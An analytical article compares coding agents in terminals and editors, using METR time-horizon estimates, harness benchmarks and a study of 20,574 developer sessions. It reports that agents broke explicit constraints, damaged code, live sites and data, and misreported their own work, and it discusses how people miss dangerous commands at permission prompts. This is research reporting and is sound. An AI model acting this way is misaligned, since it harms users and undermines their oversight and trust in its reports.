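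METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the human time. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. With $t$ for the human time and $h$ for the horizon, the curve can be written as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

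where $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$, the probability is one half. With a horizon of four hours and an illustrative $\beta$ of 1, the model would succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

GPT-5's time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes is an average over many tasks. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A developer gains little by rerunning the agent on a task it consistently fails.

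METR's human times are also for someone new to the project. A task rated at five hours would take a new hire or a freelancer five hours, but the shop's regular developer might need less.

Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a five-hour horizon doesn't have to run for five hours. Anthropic compares METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 with its own 42-minute figure for the longest turns. It argues that people give agents less freedom than they could handle, but warns that the two measures aren't directly comparable. The gap is weak evidence for Anthropic's argument, because an agent might complete a five-hour task within 42 minutes. A faster model or more parallel subagents would also shorten the run without making the task easier.

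OpenAI's data measures the size of the tasks that people request. According to Vaughan's post, the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one task worth more than eight hours of human work rose from 2.1% to 25.6% in about half a year. These lengths are automated estimates, and Virtualization Review (2026) reports that OpenAI calls the thresholds directional rather than exact. The figures also don't show whether the agent completed the tasks.

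Time horizons have grown quickly. Cotra (2026), a METR employee, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide partly because METR had few very long tasks. METR considers estimates above 16 hours on that task set unreliable.

METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. These models do worse when success depends on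 judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. A migration with a good test suite is much closer to the tasks that models do well.

The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how METR's analysis treats the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long differ little in difficulty for AI. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

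Real projects may also be harder than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and mostly automatic scoring. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from METR's measurements with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimated time horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

### Claude Code and Codex against plain harnesses

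METR takes most of its measurements with two general-purpose harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. In ReAct, the model acts, receives the result and repeats. In Triframe, one subagent suggests a strategy before each action, several propose actions and others rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out only the highest-rated action.

One critic argues in *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* that METR's harness is almost certainly worse than Claude Code and Codex, so its chart misses much of what developers gained from those products. METR had tried Claude Code as early as April 2025, and its note of 13 February 2026 reports a direct comparison on its newer tasks, contrary to the critic's claim that METR doesn't test models inside these products.

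METR ran Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in both Codex and Triframe. It then recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the data (bootstrapping). Two equally good harnesses would each have the longer horizon in about half the resamples. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. The second result leans towards Triframe, but neither difference was statistically significant.

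METR quadrupled Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million in case too small a budget had limited the products' performance. The preliminary horizon barely changed. METR also acknowledges that its connections to the two products were still rough, and that GPT-5-Codex, a model made for Codex, might do better in Codex than GPT-5. It doubts that this would more than double the horizon.

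The result is good evidence that the makers' harnesses have no large advantage on well-specified, unattended tasks, at least with those two models. METR didn't measure how much the products help someone who checks in and corrects the agent, which it notes is how people mostly use both products. It also didn't test an editor's harness.

### How much of the advantage comes from the terminal

Bui argues that terminal agents offer "unprecedented autonomy" on long tasks because they work where developers already manage source control, run builds and deploy software. The terminal also works over remote connections and on servers with no display. Bui describes assistants in editors as reactive and needing constant human oversight. The paper's stated purpose is to share design decisions and lessons, so Bui supports these claims more with engineering reasons than with a controlled comparison.

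OpenDev's design weakens part of the argument. It has both a terminal and a web interface, and both create their agents with the same function. The agent layer doesn't depend on either interface, so a user in a browser gets the same compaction, reminders, memory and subagents. An editor could include all of these, and Copilot's harnesses already have compaction and hooks. But OpenDev's terminal interface asks for approval with a dialog that blocks until the user answers, while its web interface checks for the answer asynchronously.

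Copilot can also use a shell through its terminal tool, so it can run the same builds and tests as a terminal agent if it has the same machine and permissions. With the Agent Host, a Copilot session can now keep running after its window closes.

The clearest advantage of a terminal agent is that it needs little other software. A script can start Claude Code on a bare server, wait for it to exit and pass its output to another program. VS Code's standalone Agent Host can now run on a remote machine too, but a single command is still easier to put in a nightly job. A terminal agent also has no open tabs or editor extensions adding to its context, so a run is easier to repeat, as long as the developer records any plugins and project instructions.

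How long an agent persists also depends on how its model was trained. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained versions of a small model to imitate recordings of terminal work cut off at different lengths, then tested them all in the same terminal harness. Versions trained on only about the first 4,000 tokens tended to stop too early. The 12,000-token version solved the most tasks, 29, and averaged 10.8 steps in its successful runs. The 16,000-token version solved 26 and averaged 12.7 steps. The best length may be different for a much larger model.

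## What 20,574 real sessions show

METR compared harnesses on well-specified tasks with nobody watching. In everyday use, people give vaguer instructions, look at the result and object when it is wrong. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026) examines those objections in 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public repositories, comparing editor with terminal sessions. Developers objected less often per turn in the terminal, but a larger share of their objections there were about ignored instructions, and the damage extended further. Much of that contrast may come from differences in the agents, tasks and dates between the two groups rather than from the editor or the terminal.

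### Two sets of logs

Both sets of logs come from developers who chose to publish their sessions. SpecStory, a tool that saves chat histories as text files inside a project, supplied 14,789 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026, including 2,588 from terminal agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected the other 5,785 between January and April 2026 using Entire.io, which records agents' sessions and links them to commits.

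The IDE group has 12,231 sessions, including 3,234 from Cursor, a code editor with its own agent, and 366 from GitHub Copilot. The remaining 8,631, about 71% of the group, have no label because early SpecStory exports didn't record the agent. The CLI group has 8,343 sessions, of which 6,648, or 80%, come from Claude Code. OpenCode, an open-source terminal agent, has 624 and Codex has 517. The rest come from Gemini CLI, Cursor's terminal version and unlabeled agents.

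### How the study counted objections

Tang and colleagues count a breakdown as a misalignment episode only if the developer objected to it in the chat. Suppose the shop's developer asks an agent to fix the discount and leave the tax code alone, and the agent edits `tax.js` as well. This counts as an episode if the developer replies "I told you not to touch that", but not if they undo the edit without commenting on it.

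The researchers found the episodes in three passes with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model:

1. The model read each session as a whole and listed possible episodes, quoting the turns that supported each one. It found 29,896.
2. It checked each candidate against its quotations and kept 16,118. Many of the rejected candidates relied on something the log didn't show, such as whether the agent had really run a command. Others criticised behaviour that hadn't bothered the developer.
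3. It labelled each remaining episode with what went wrong, the likely cause, any damage and how the problem ended.

Two people then reviewed 200 of the episodes and judged 93% of them genuine (95% confidence interval: 89% to 96%). They also read 30 whole sessions to look for missed episodes and gave the extraction an average score of 1.77 out of 2. The researchers repeated the extraction on 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8, which found 362 episodes, compared with 340 for GPT-5.4.

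The episodes' labels are less reliable than the episodes themselves. GPT-5.4 agreed with the experts on 84% of symptoms but only 64% of damage ratings. One of the paper's examples also fits its label poorly. A developer wanted passwordless login, and the agent's changes to the cloud configuration destroyed the existing users' data. The paper labels this as breaking an explicit constraint but describes the constraint as one the agent should have inferred.

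The count is also strict. In the early SWE-chat release that supplied most of the CLI sessions, users pushed back in 41% of turns, about eight times the episode rate Tang and colleagues found in the CLI group. One episode can cover several objections, and SWE-chat counts milder corrections, such as a user pointing out something the agent overlooked. The episode rates are therefore more useful for comparing the two groups than for judging how often agents annoy people.

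### Shares and rates

All the differences that the paper draws between the two groups are statistically significant:

| | IDE | CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Median user turns per session | 3 | 5 |
| Episodes per turn | 0.132 | 0.051 |
| **Share of episodes** | | |
| Agent broke an explicit constraint | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Agent wrote faulty code | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Agent misreported its own work | 20.36% | 26.66% |
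| Episode damaged the code or another system | 8.98% | 7.67% |
| **Where that damage fell** | | |
| Code or current task | 83.67% | 58.85% |
| Wider project, including Git history | 12.70% | 31.03% |
| Environment or configuration | 2.03% | 2.30% |
| External state, such as a live website | 1.60% | 7.82% |

It would be easy to conclude that terminal agents break constraints more often. But 49.49% is a share of the CLI episodes, and those were much rarer per turn. Multiplying each share by the episode rate gives a different picture:

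| Episodes per 1,000 turns | IDE | CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Broken constraints | 43 | 25 |
| Faulty code | 30 | 4 |
| Any system damage | 12 | 4 |
| Damage to the wider project | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Damage to external state | 0.19 | 0.31 |

Developers in editors reported more broken constraints and more faulty code per turn than developers in the terminal. Ignored instructions make up a larger share of terminal complaints than bugs do. Damage to external state is the only problem in the table with a higher rate in the terminal.

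### A worked example: damage outside the project

External damage matters most for an agent working overnight, because Git can restore a deleted file but can't recall an email to customers. The chance that an episode caused external damage is the share of episodes with any system damage, multiplied by the share of that damage that reached external state:

$$\text{IDE: } 0.0898 \times 0.0160 \approx 0.0014 \qquad \text{CLI: } 0.0767 \times 0.0782 \approx 0.0060$$

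That is about 0.14% of IDE episodes and 0.60% of CLI episodes, roughly a fourfold gap. But IDE episodes were more frequent, so the gap per turn is smaller:

$$\text{IDE: } 0.132 \times 0.0014 \approx 0.00019 \qquad \text{CLI: } 0.051 \times 0.0060 \approx 0.00031$$

The CLI rate is only about 1.6 times as high per turn, but 3.3 times as high per session because CLI sessions have more turns. Which ratio to use depends on the decision. A developer judging the risk of giving one more instruction would use the rate per turn, while someone planning a whole migration might care more about the rate per session.

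The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The labels for damage are accurate enough to count rare events.
- The rate per turn is an average over all turns in a group, not an average of each session's rate. The figures support this, as they imply about 6.5 turns per IDE session, the same as in an earlier study of many of the same logs.
- A turn represents a similar amount of work in both groups. This is doubtful, since one turn in a terminal agent might cover a question or a whole migration.
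- Developers in both groups were equally likely to notice external damage and complain about it in the chat.

The counts are also small, at about 15 episodes of external damage in the IDE group and 34 in the CLI group, calculated from the published percentages. If those episodes were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the ratio per turn would run from about 0.9 to 3.0, which includes 1, or no difference. The fourfold gap per episode is better supported, with an interval from about 2.3 to 7.7.

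Changing a few labels could also change the result. The instructions to GPT-5.4 list deployments under external state, but one of the paper's examples of damage to the project is an agent that deployed the wrong page to a live host. Combining the two categories gives a rate of 1.7 per thousand turns for IDE sessions and 1.5 for CLI sessions, which removes the terminal's apparent disadvantage. Only 11 of the 16,118 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, and five of those involved external state.

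### What else could explain the contrast

Timing is probably the most serious problem. The CLI sessions come mostly from the later months. Across the whole dataset, episodes became rarer over time, with broken constraints making up a growing share of them and faulty code a shrinking one. CLI sessions differ from editor sessions in much the same way, so later sessions would probably look more like CLI sessions even if they all came from an editor.

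The overall rate fell by about 0.000264 episodes per turn each day. At that pace, it would take around ten months to fall from 0.132 to 0.051. The daily decline overstates the effect of time, because the growing proportion of CLI sessions caused part of it. Tang and colleagues checked that the main shifts in symptoms ran in the same direction within each group, but they don't compare IDE and CLI sessions from the same months.

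The agents also differ. The CLI group is mainly Claude Code sessions, and the editor group is Cursor sessions plus thousands of unlabelled ones. SpecStory's exports don't record the model, so the researchers couldn't separate the model's effect from the harness's. They repeated the comparison using only SpecStory's logs, which removes differences between the two logging tools. Broken constraints then made up 44.75% of CLI episodes and faulty code 11.65%. The gaps between CLI and editor sessions narrowed on both measures but remained significant.

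People may also choose the terminal for different work. In *Programming by Chat*, an earlier study of SpecStory's editor logs, Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that 67.3% of the repositories had a single contributor and that the median repository had 15 commits over four active days. A project that small may have no live website or customer database for an agent to damage, whichever interface the developer uses. The earlier study left out 1,705 terminal sessions, partly because their logs mixed the user's messages with tool output and system callbacks. The later study separates these before analysis, but any callback misclassified as a user's message would add a turn and make the CLI rate look lower.

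The logs for both groups miss errors that people fixed without telling the agent, though perhaps not equally. Someone in an editor can easily correct a wrong line or click undo, so the logs probably miss many small coding errors in IDE sessions. Damage to a live website is harder to fix without the agent's involvement. IDE sessions may therefore have had even more faulty code than the table suggests.

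The method can also detect almost nothing in the longest autonomous runs. If a developer gives one instruction and the agent works all night, the developer sends no second message that could contain an objection, so the session can't contain an episode. The median Codex session in the data had one user turn. A low rate of objections can mean that the agent did well or that nobody replied.

The study provides very little evidence about Copilot. Copilot's 366 labelled sessions make up 3% of the IDE group, and the list of CLI agents doesn't include Copilot CLI. The logs also end in April 2026, before VS Code introduced the Agent Host and moved Copilot to the shared harness. Tang and colleagues describe the contrasts as differences between deployment settings, not effects of the interface. Isolating the interface's effect would take a controlled experiment with the same model, tasks and permissions.

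### A user study of Copilot and OpenHands

*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025), later presented at the CHI 2026 conference, describes a controlled experiment with 20 students who regularly used GitHub Copilot. The students worked with both Copilot and OpenHands, an open-source coding agent that none of them had tried. Three of the four researchers were affiliated with All Hands AI, the company that develops OpenHands.

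Each student had 40 minutes with each tool, in random order, and worked on two tasks of the same type. Some collected and analysed data from the web, others added features to an existing project, and the rest fixed bugs. The researchers chose or adapted problems that OpenHands had failed to solve alone in an earlier evaluation.

Students solved 25% of the tasks correctly with Copilot and 60% with OpenHands, which corresponds to 5 and 12 students out of 20. Among those who succeeded, Copilot users spent an average of 25.1 minutes and OpenHands users 12.5. Both differences were statistically significant, but the times were measured differently. The researchers counted the whole task for Copilot, but only the time between the agent's last action and its response to the user's next message for OpenHands. With the agent's working time included, OpenHands took 27.9 minutes, so it required less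 of the students' attention but saved no time overall. The Copilot average is also based on only five people.

OpenHands helped most with routine work. It installed packages, set up the environment and ran the code without instructions. Copilot users had to do this themselves, and one spent about eight minutes on setup. But 55% of the students understood Copilot's output better, and most would still rather use Copilot in future. One student complained to OpenHands that it had created 10 files with more than 1,000 lines each.

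This study doesn't test whether people collaborate closely in editors and delegate in terminals, though Tang and colleagues cite it as support for that idea. Nobody in it worked with a terminal agent. The students used OpenHands through a web application with an embedded editor. They could also choose their model in Copilot, while OpenHands always used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The main difference was that OpenHands could run the code and act on the results. Copilot already had an agent mode in preview that could do this, but with Copilot the students ran their code by hand.

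*From Assistants to Agents* (Appelt and Glauben, 2026) compared Copilot's Ask and Agent modes by giving 24 developers tasks in an unfamiliar existing project. Both modes run inside the editor, so the comparison separates the effect of automation from that of the interface. Developers moved from active collaboration to passive supervision when they used the agent. This suggests that the amount of work people hand over affects their behaviour more directly than the interface they use.

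### How much of the code survives

Objections in a chat show that something went wrong, but not how much of the agent's work was useful. Baumann and colleagues measured this by replaying every edit an agent made and comparing the result with the code the developer committed. In the September 2026 version of SWE-chat, which has almost 18,000 sessions, 59.4% of the lines that agents wrote reached a commit. At that rate, if an agent wrote 100 lines for the shop's migration, about 59 would end up in the project. Developers would delete about 30, and the agent or the developer would rewrite most of the rest.

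The figure was 44.3% in the April version. Agents may have improved, but the dataset also grew from 205 repositories to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 68.8%. The rise could partly reflect different users and projects.

A deleted line may still have helped the developer see what they wanted, so the 59.4% survival rate may understate how useful the agent's code was. However, when the researchers checked 100 deletions by hand, 92 had left no trace in the commit. Missing sessions probably cause a larger error in the other direction. If a developer abandons everything the agent wrote, they make no commit and the session never enters the dataset, so the true survival rate may be lower.

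Survival is also a weak measure of quality. In 41.1% of sessions, the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, which the researchers call vibe coding. More of the agent's lines survived in those sessions (65.0%) than in sessions where the developer and agent both contributed (55.9%). But an automated scanner found 0.47 new security problems per 1,000 lines in the vibe-coded commits, compared with 0.15 in the shared ones and 0.12 in code that people wrote themselves. Differences in project type may explain some of this gap. Still, a high survival rate could mean that nobody reviewed the code closely.

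SWE-chat consists mostly of terminal sessions, so it can't show whether more code survives in an editor than in the terminal. About 16% of its sessions come from Entire.io's own repository, whose developers are not typical users.

### Who catches the mistakes

Tang and colleagues argue that coding agents appear safe largely because developers keep correcting them. In 90.50% of episodes, the only harm was wasted effort or lost trust. A resolution was visible in 9.33% of episodes, and in 91.49% of those the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected. A developer who follows each step in an editor can stop a mistake before it spreads, but can't do so when an agent works in the background for hours.

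The 91.49% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because an episode counts only if the developer objected. Errors that an agent notices and repairs before anyone complains will rarely appear in the data. IDE sessions had about three times as much damage per turn as terminal sessions, although most of it stayed in the code, where a developer could repair it.

Other evidence suggests that people's corrections improve the result as well as limit the damage. In SWE-chat's Claude Code sessions, users interrupted or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. In the Chen study, students working with OpenHands solved problems that the agent had failed to solve alone. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues watched 19 developers use an agent inside an editor on 33 open issues. According to the earlier study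 by Tang and colleagues, this research found that small steps often worked better than handing over the whole task at once.

But a person who is present may still approve a dangerous command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment for the company, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary prompts, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was making the case for its own feature. The testers also weren't working on projects they cared about, so developers might be more careful with their own code. Still, the decline over a session suggests that people may catch fewer dangerous commands during long tasks.

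People pay more attention to plans than to permission prompts. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Similarly, in SWE-chat, the tool call Claude Code uses to leave planning mode makes up only 0.1% of all calls, but 14.7% of the last calls before a user interrupts. A plan can help the developer notice that the agent has misunderstood the task, whereas a permission prompt shows one command with little context.

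The protection in an editor therefore comes from a person reading the plan and the changes. If the shop's developer starts the migration in VS Code with Autopilot on and goes home, nobody is there to object when the agent edits the tax code. A developer who uses Claude Code in a terminal but reviews each module before allowing the next one has more protection.

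## The same model in different harnesses

Unlike the SpecStory logs, a benchmark can separate the harness's effect from the model's by giving one model the same tasks in two harnesses and counting how many it completes in each. On most such tests, the completion rates of well-made harnesses are within a few percentage points of each other, while their token use differs much more. There are some large exceptions, including one that involves Copilot inside an editor.

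### GitHub's test of Copilot CLI

In June 2026, GitHub compared Copilot CLI with the model makers' own harnesses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 ran in Copilot CLI and Claude Code, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 ran in Copilot CLI and Codex CLI. GitHub used five benchmarks:

- SWE-bench Verified has 500 bug fixes from open-source Python projects.
- SWE-bench Pro has harder tasks that need changes in more places.
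- SkillsBench tests how well an agent uses skills.
- TerminalBench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks.
- Win-Hill, an internal GitHub benchmark, runs tasks in Windows containers.

Every run was headless. The agent received one prompt, could use all its tools without asking for approval, and had two hours. GitHub gave the harnesses equal context windows and the same medium setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning a model does before it acts.

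It also turned off web tools, which was sensible because the fixes for many of these bugs are public. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) left web access on in early runs of a similar test, and agents fetched the published fix in 71% of trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models.

In 20 comparisons, covering four models on five benchmarks, Copilot CLI completed fewer tasks than the model maker's own harness in six and at least as many in the other 14. The losses followed little pattern. With the Claude models, Copilot was ahead on SWE-bench Verified and behind on SkillsBench, and with the GPT models it was the other way round. GitHub describes this as "effective parity", since the differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

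The token results are more consistent. Copilot CLI used fewer tokens in 18 of the 20 comparisons. Both exceptions were on SWE-bench Verified, where it used 7% more with GPT-5.4 and 4% more with GPT-5.5.

### What equal tools can't show

In GitHub's main comparison, each harness used its own built-in tools, without tool servers or tool search (deferred loading of tool definitions). The scores therefore include any effect of those tools, such as Copilot's editing tool, but not the effect of extensions or tool servers that a user might add.

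Suppose the shop's developer has connected several servers that offer 60 extra tools. One harness puts all 60 definitions in every prompt, and the model sometimes queries the database when it should have read a file. Another harness loads only the tools' names, avoids this problem, and might complete many more tasks in everyday use. In GitHub's test, both would start with no extra tools and could score the same, whether the everyday difference was zero or 20 points. Removing the tools is a good way to isolate the rest of the harness, but a tie doesn't show how well each harness handles extra tools.

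GitHub ran a separate analysis of TerminalBench 2.0 with default settings, which left tool search on in Claude Code and GitHub's tool server connected to Copilot CLI. Copilot matched or beat the other harnesses on completion and cost. But the harnesses differed in more than their tools, so this analysis can't isolate the tools' effect either.

The reporting rule for small benchmarks is a further weakness. When a benchmark had fewer than 100 tasks, GitHub ran each combination five times and reported the best run. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so it overstates what a developer can expect from a single overnight migration. The rule also favors less consistent harnesses. If two harnesses both average 60%, one with a standard deviation of 2 points and the other with 4, their best runs would average 62.3% and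 64.7%.

GitHub also sells Copilot, uses benchmarks like these to improve it, and published results for only some of the benchmarks it tracks. Copilot's harness may fit these tasks better than unfamiliar ones. However, GitHub claims only parity with rival harnesses, which is modest for a seller, and it made the comparison demanding by testing each rival with models from the company that makes that harness.

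The results don't cover Copilot in VS Code, because none of the runs took place in an editor and VS Code still used the Local harness by default in June.

### Copilot in Visual Studio before and after the change

The closest thing to an experiment inside an editor came in November 2026, when Copilot Chat in Visual Studio moved to the shared harness. Abo Sheasha reports that with GPT-5.6 Sol, the old version completed 103 of 157 C# tasks (65.6%) and the new one completed 124 (79.0%), a rise of 13.4 percentage points. Windows Central's *Microsoft upgrades Copilot for Visual Studio to reduce AI coding mistakes* gives the gain as about 20%, which is relative to the old total.

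Microsoft's .NET team built the benchmark from real issues in C# projects, including web services, cloud applications and Windows desktop programs. A task counted as complete only if its failing tests passed and no previously passing test failed.

Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gain. Given the totals, the two versions could have disagreed on at most 87 tasks. If they had, a gap of 21 or more would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. They probably disagreed on far fewer, since both ran the same model, and that would make chance an even less likely explanation. The new version did better with every model Microsoft tested, but 21 was the largest gain, so the evidence that the new version is better is stronger than the evidence for how much better it is.

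The change replaced the whole harness, including the prompts, the tools and the handling of context, so the result can't show which part helped. Microsoft also added chat features that let users give a new instruction in the middle of a task, see what each request costs and follow a subagent's steps, and the answers are shorter. The new features presumably made no difference to an automated benchmark.

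A 13-point gain is compatible with the near-tie in GitHub's test. GitHub compared harnesses that their makers were all tuning for the models tested, whereas Visual Studio replaced an older engine with one of those harnesses and kept the same editor. If earlier studies found Copilot in Visual Studio weaker than a terminal agent, the old harness could have been the cause, with the editor making little difference.

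The figure doesn't apply to VS Code, which had a different old harness. Until Microsoft removes the Local harness, users can compare it directly with the Copilot harness in VS Code by running the same tasks with the same model.

### Swapping the harness and repeating the run

A model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next with nothing changed, so a difference between harnesses means little unless it exceeds the difference between two identical runs. Liu and Han measured both differences. They ran seven models in three harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. The last is a minimal harness with a shell as its only tool and no compaction.

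On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, repeating the same run changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Changing the harness also changed 13%, and changing the model changed 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 tasks in three runs of Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

Four of the models also ran on the benchmark's other tasks. Averaged over those models, Claude Code led mini-SWE-agent by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. A single run could still be misleading. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses finished within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, which would have been statistically significant on its own, but the difference over both runs together was not.

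*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) reports a similar result on private tasks that the models are unlikely to have seen in training. Each model ran in its maker's harness and in deepagents, an open harness that works with any maker's models. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% of 80 tasks in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in deepagents. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in deepagents. The interval for the Opus difference runs from 10 points worse in Anthropic's harness to 7.5 points better, so a moderate difference is still possible.

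The Opus average also combines opposite results for two kinds of task. Anthropic's harness was 9 points behind on repairs to existing projects and almost 24 points ahead on programming-contest problems. Arjmandi divided the tasks this way after seeing the results and asks for a new study to confirm the pattern. If it is confirmed, the repair result is more relevant to a developer planning a migration.

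Costs vary more than completion rates. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends 800. Over a 100-step migration, the difference adds up to about 1.6 million input tokens, although caching makes most of them cheap. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive of Liu and Han's harnesses cost three to four times as much per task as the cheapest, but with Opus 5.5 the difference was 8%.

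With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the harness with the shortest prompt used the most tokens. The model took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code. Token use can differ much more between other harnesses. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found pass rates 0 to 8 points apart, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, another open-source agent.

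### Mismatched models and crowded context windows

Harness effects are much larger in some pairings. *RealCLI* (2026) ran the same models in Claude Code, in Codex and in Terminus-2, a harness from the Terminal-Bench project. Two of its execution scores show how badly a maker's harness can suit a rival's model:

| Model | Claude Code | Codex | Terminus-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 58.2 | 46.5 | 65.4 |
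| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.6 | 58.5 | 51.5 |

Opus 5 scored 11.7 points lower in Codex than in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.9 points lower in Claude Code than in Codex. But a model doesn't always do best in its maker's harness. Opus 5 scored higher in Terminus-2 than in Claude Code. Some of these gaps may be run-to-run variation.

*kw-bench* (2026) traces part of the problem to assumptions about the model that are built into the harnesses. Claude Code returned PDF files as page images, which suits Claude's vision but can burden another model. It fed 6.78 million characters of tool output back to the model over the run, compared with 291,000 in OpenCode. The model couldn't call Codex's patch tool through the connection used.

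One missing feature can also account for a large gap. With Qwen3.8-27B, Liu and Han found OpenCode 8 to 9 points behind the other two harnesses. When one of the model's responses reached the maximum length, Claude Code prompted the model to continue but OpenCode didn't. This ended 34 of OpenCode's trials, 33 of which failed. Raising the length limit seemed to help, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant. OpenCode wasn't weaker in general, since with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks.

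Mismatches matter for Copilot because it offers more than 20 models from several makers, and its harness needs tuning for each.

Long tasks may widen the gap between harnesses by filling the context window. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, compared two ways of managing context within one harness. In a window of only 20,480 tokens, the better method raised the number of solved SWE-bench Verified tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. In a wide window, the two methods performed about equally on that benchmark. Harnesses that perform equally on short tasks could therefore still differ on a long migration.

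Other evidence points to a smaller effect. Without compaction, mini-SWE-agent ran out of context on 11 of the 45 hard tasks with Qwen3.8-27B, but the model failed most of these in the other harnesses too. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents chains of 20 requests and found that no harness completed more chains than mini-SWE-agent. Three of the four models stayed within 5 points of their mini-SWE-agent score in every harness but one. The fourth was GLM-5.3-Flash, and its completion rate was 29 points lower in Codex CLI. On work of this length, a poor match between model and harness seems to be a greater risk than a simple harness.

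### Copilot Fusion and the public rankings

Rankings of coding agents usually compare agents that differ in both model and harness, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. GitHub's Copilot Fusion, launched on 28 October 2026, makes this harder still. Franzen (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Fusion mixes models to achieve near-Opus 5.5 coding performance*, describes a system that routes requests among models and coordinates them within a task. It might let one model do all the work, switch to a stronger model, or have one model review another's output.

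The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a Coding Agent Index that averages three benchmarks. In its *GitHub Copilot Fusion orchestrates Anthropic and OpenAI models* (2026), Copilot CLI with Fusion at its highest setting scored 71 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 57 on questions about existing code, and 51 on FrontierCode, which grades changes by whether a project's maintainer would accept them. Its average, rounded to 60, was two points below that of Claude Code with Opus 5.5, but it cost $5.59 per task instead of $11.42.

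By early December, Fusion was first, also with 60 points. 凤凰网's *GitHub Copilot Fusion登顶AI编程智能体榜，任务成本最高降67%* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists Google's Antigravity CLI with Gemini 4 Neon at 59 and Claude Code with Claude Fable 5.2 at 58. The two scores of 60 aren't comparable. According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, version 2.1 of the index introduced a new edition of FrontierCode and corrected Terminal-Bench's grading. The index has had eight versions since May.

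Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, advertised a cost reduction of up to 67%, which matches the difference between Fusion's $4.13 per task and the $12.61 for Claude Code with Opus 5.5. Fusion's two-point lead is over a different rival, the third-placed Claude Code entry, which used Fable 5.2.

Neither figure isolates the effect of Copilot's harness, because Fusion can use several models on a task while the Claude Code entries name one. Artificial Analysis plans to run GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-6 Luna in several harnesses, but its *Coding Agent Benchmarks* still listed this comparison as "coming soon" on 23 November. An earlier version of the index compared Claude Code, Cursor CLI and OpenCode, all running Opus 4.7, but did not include Copilot.

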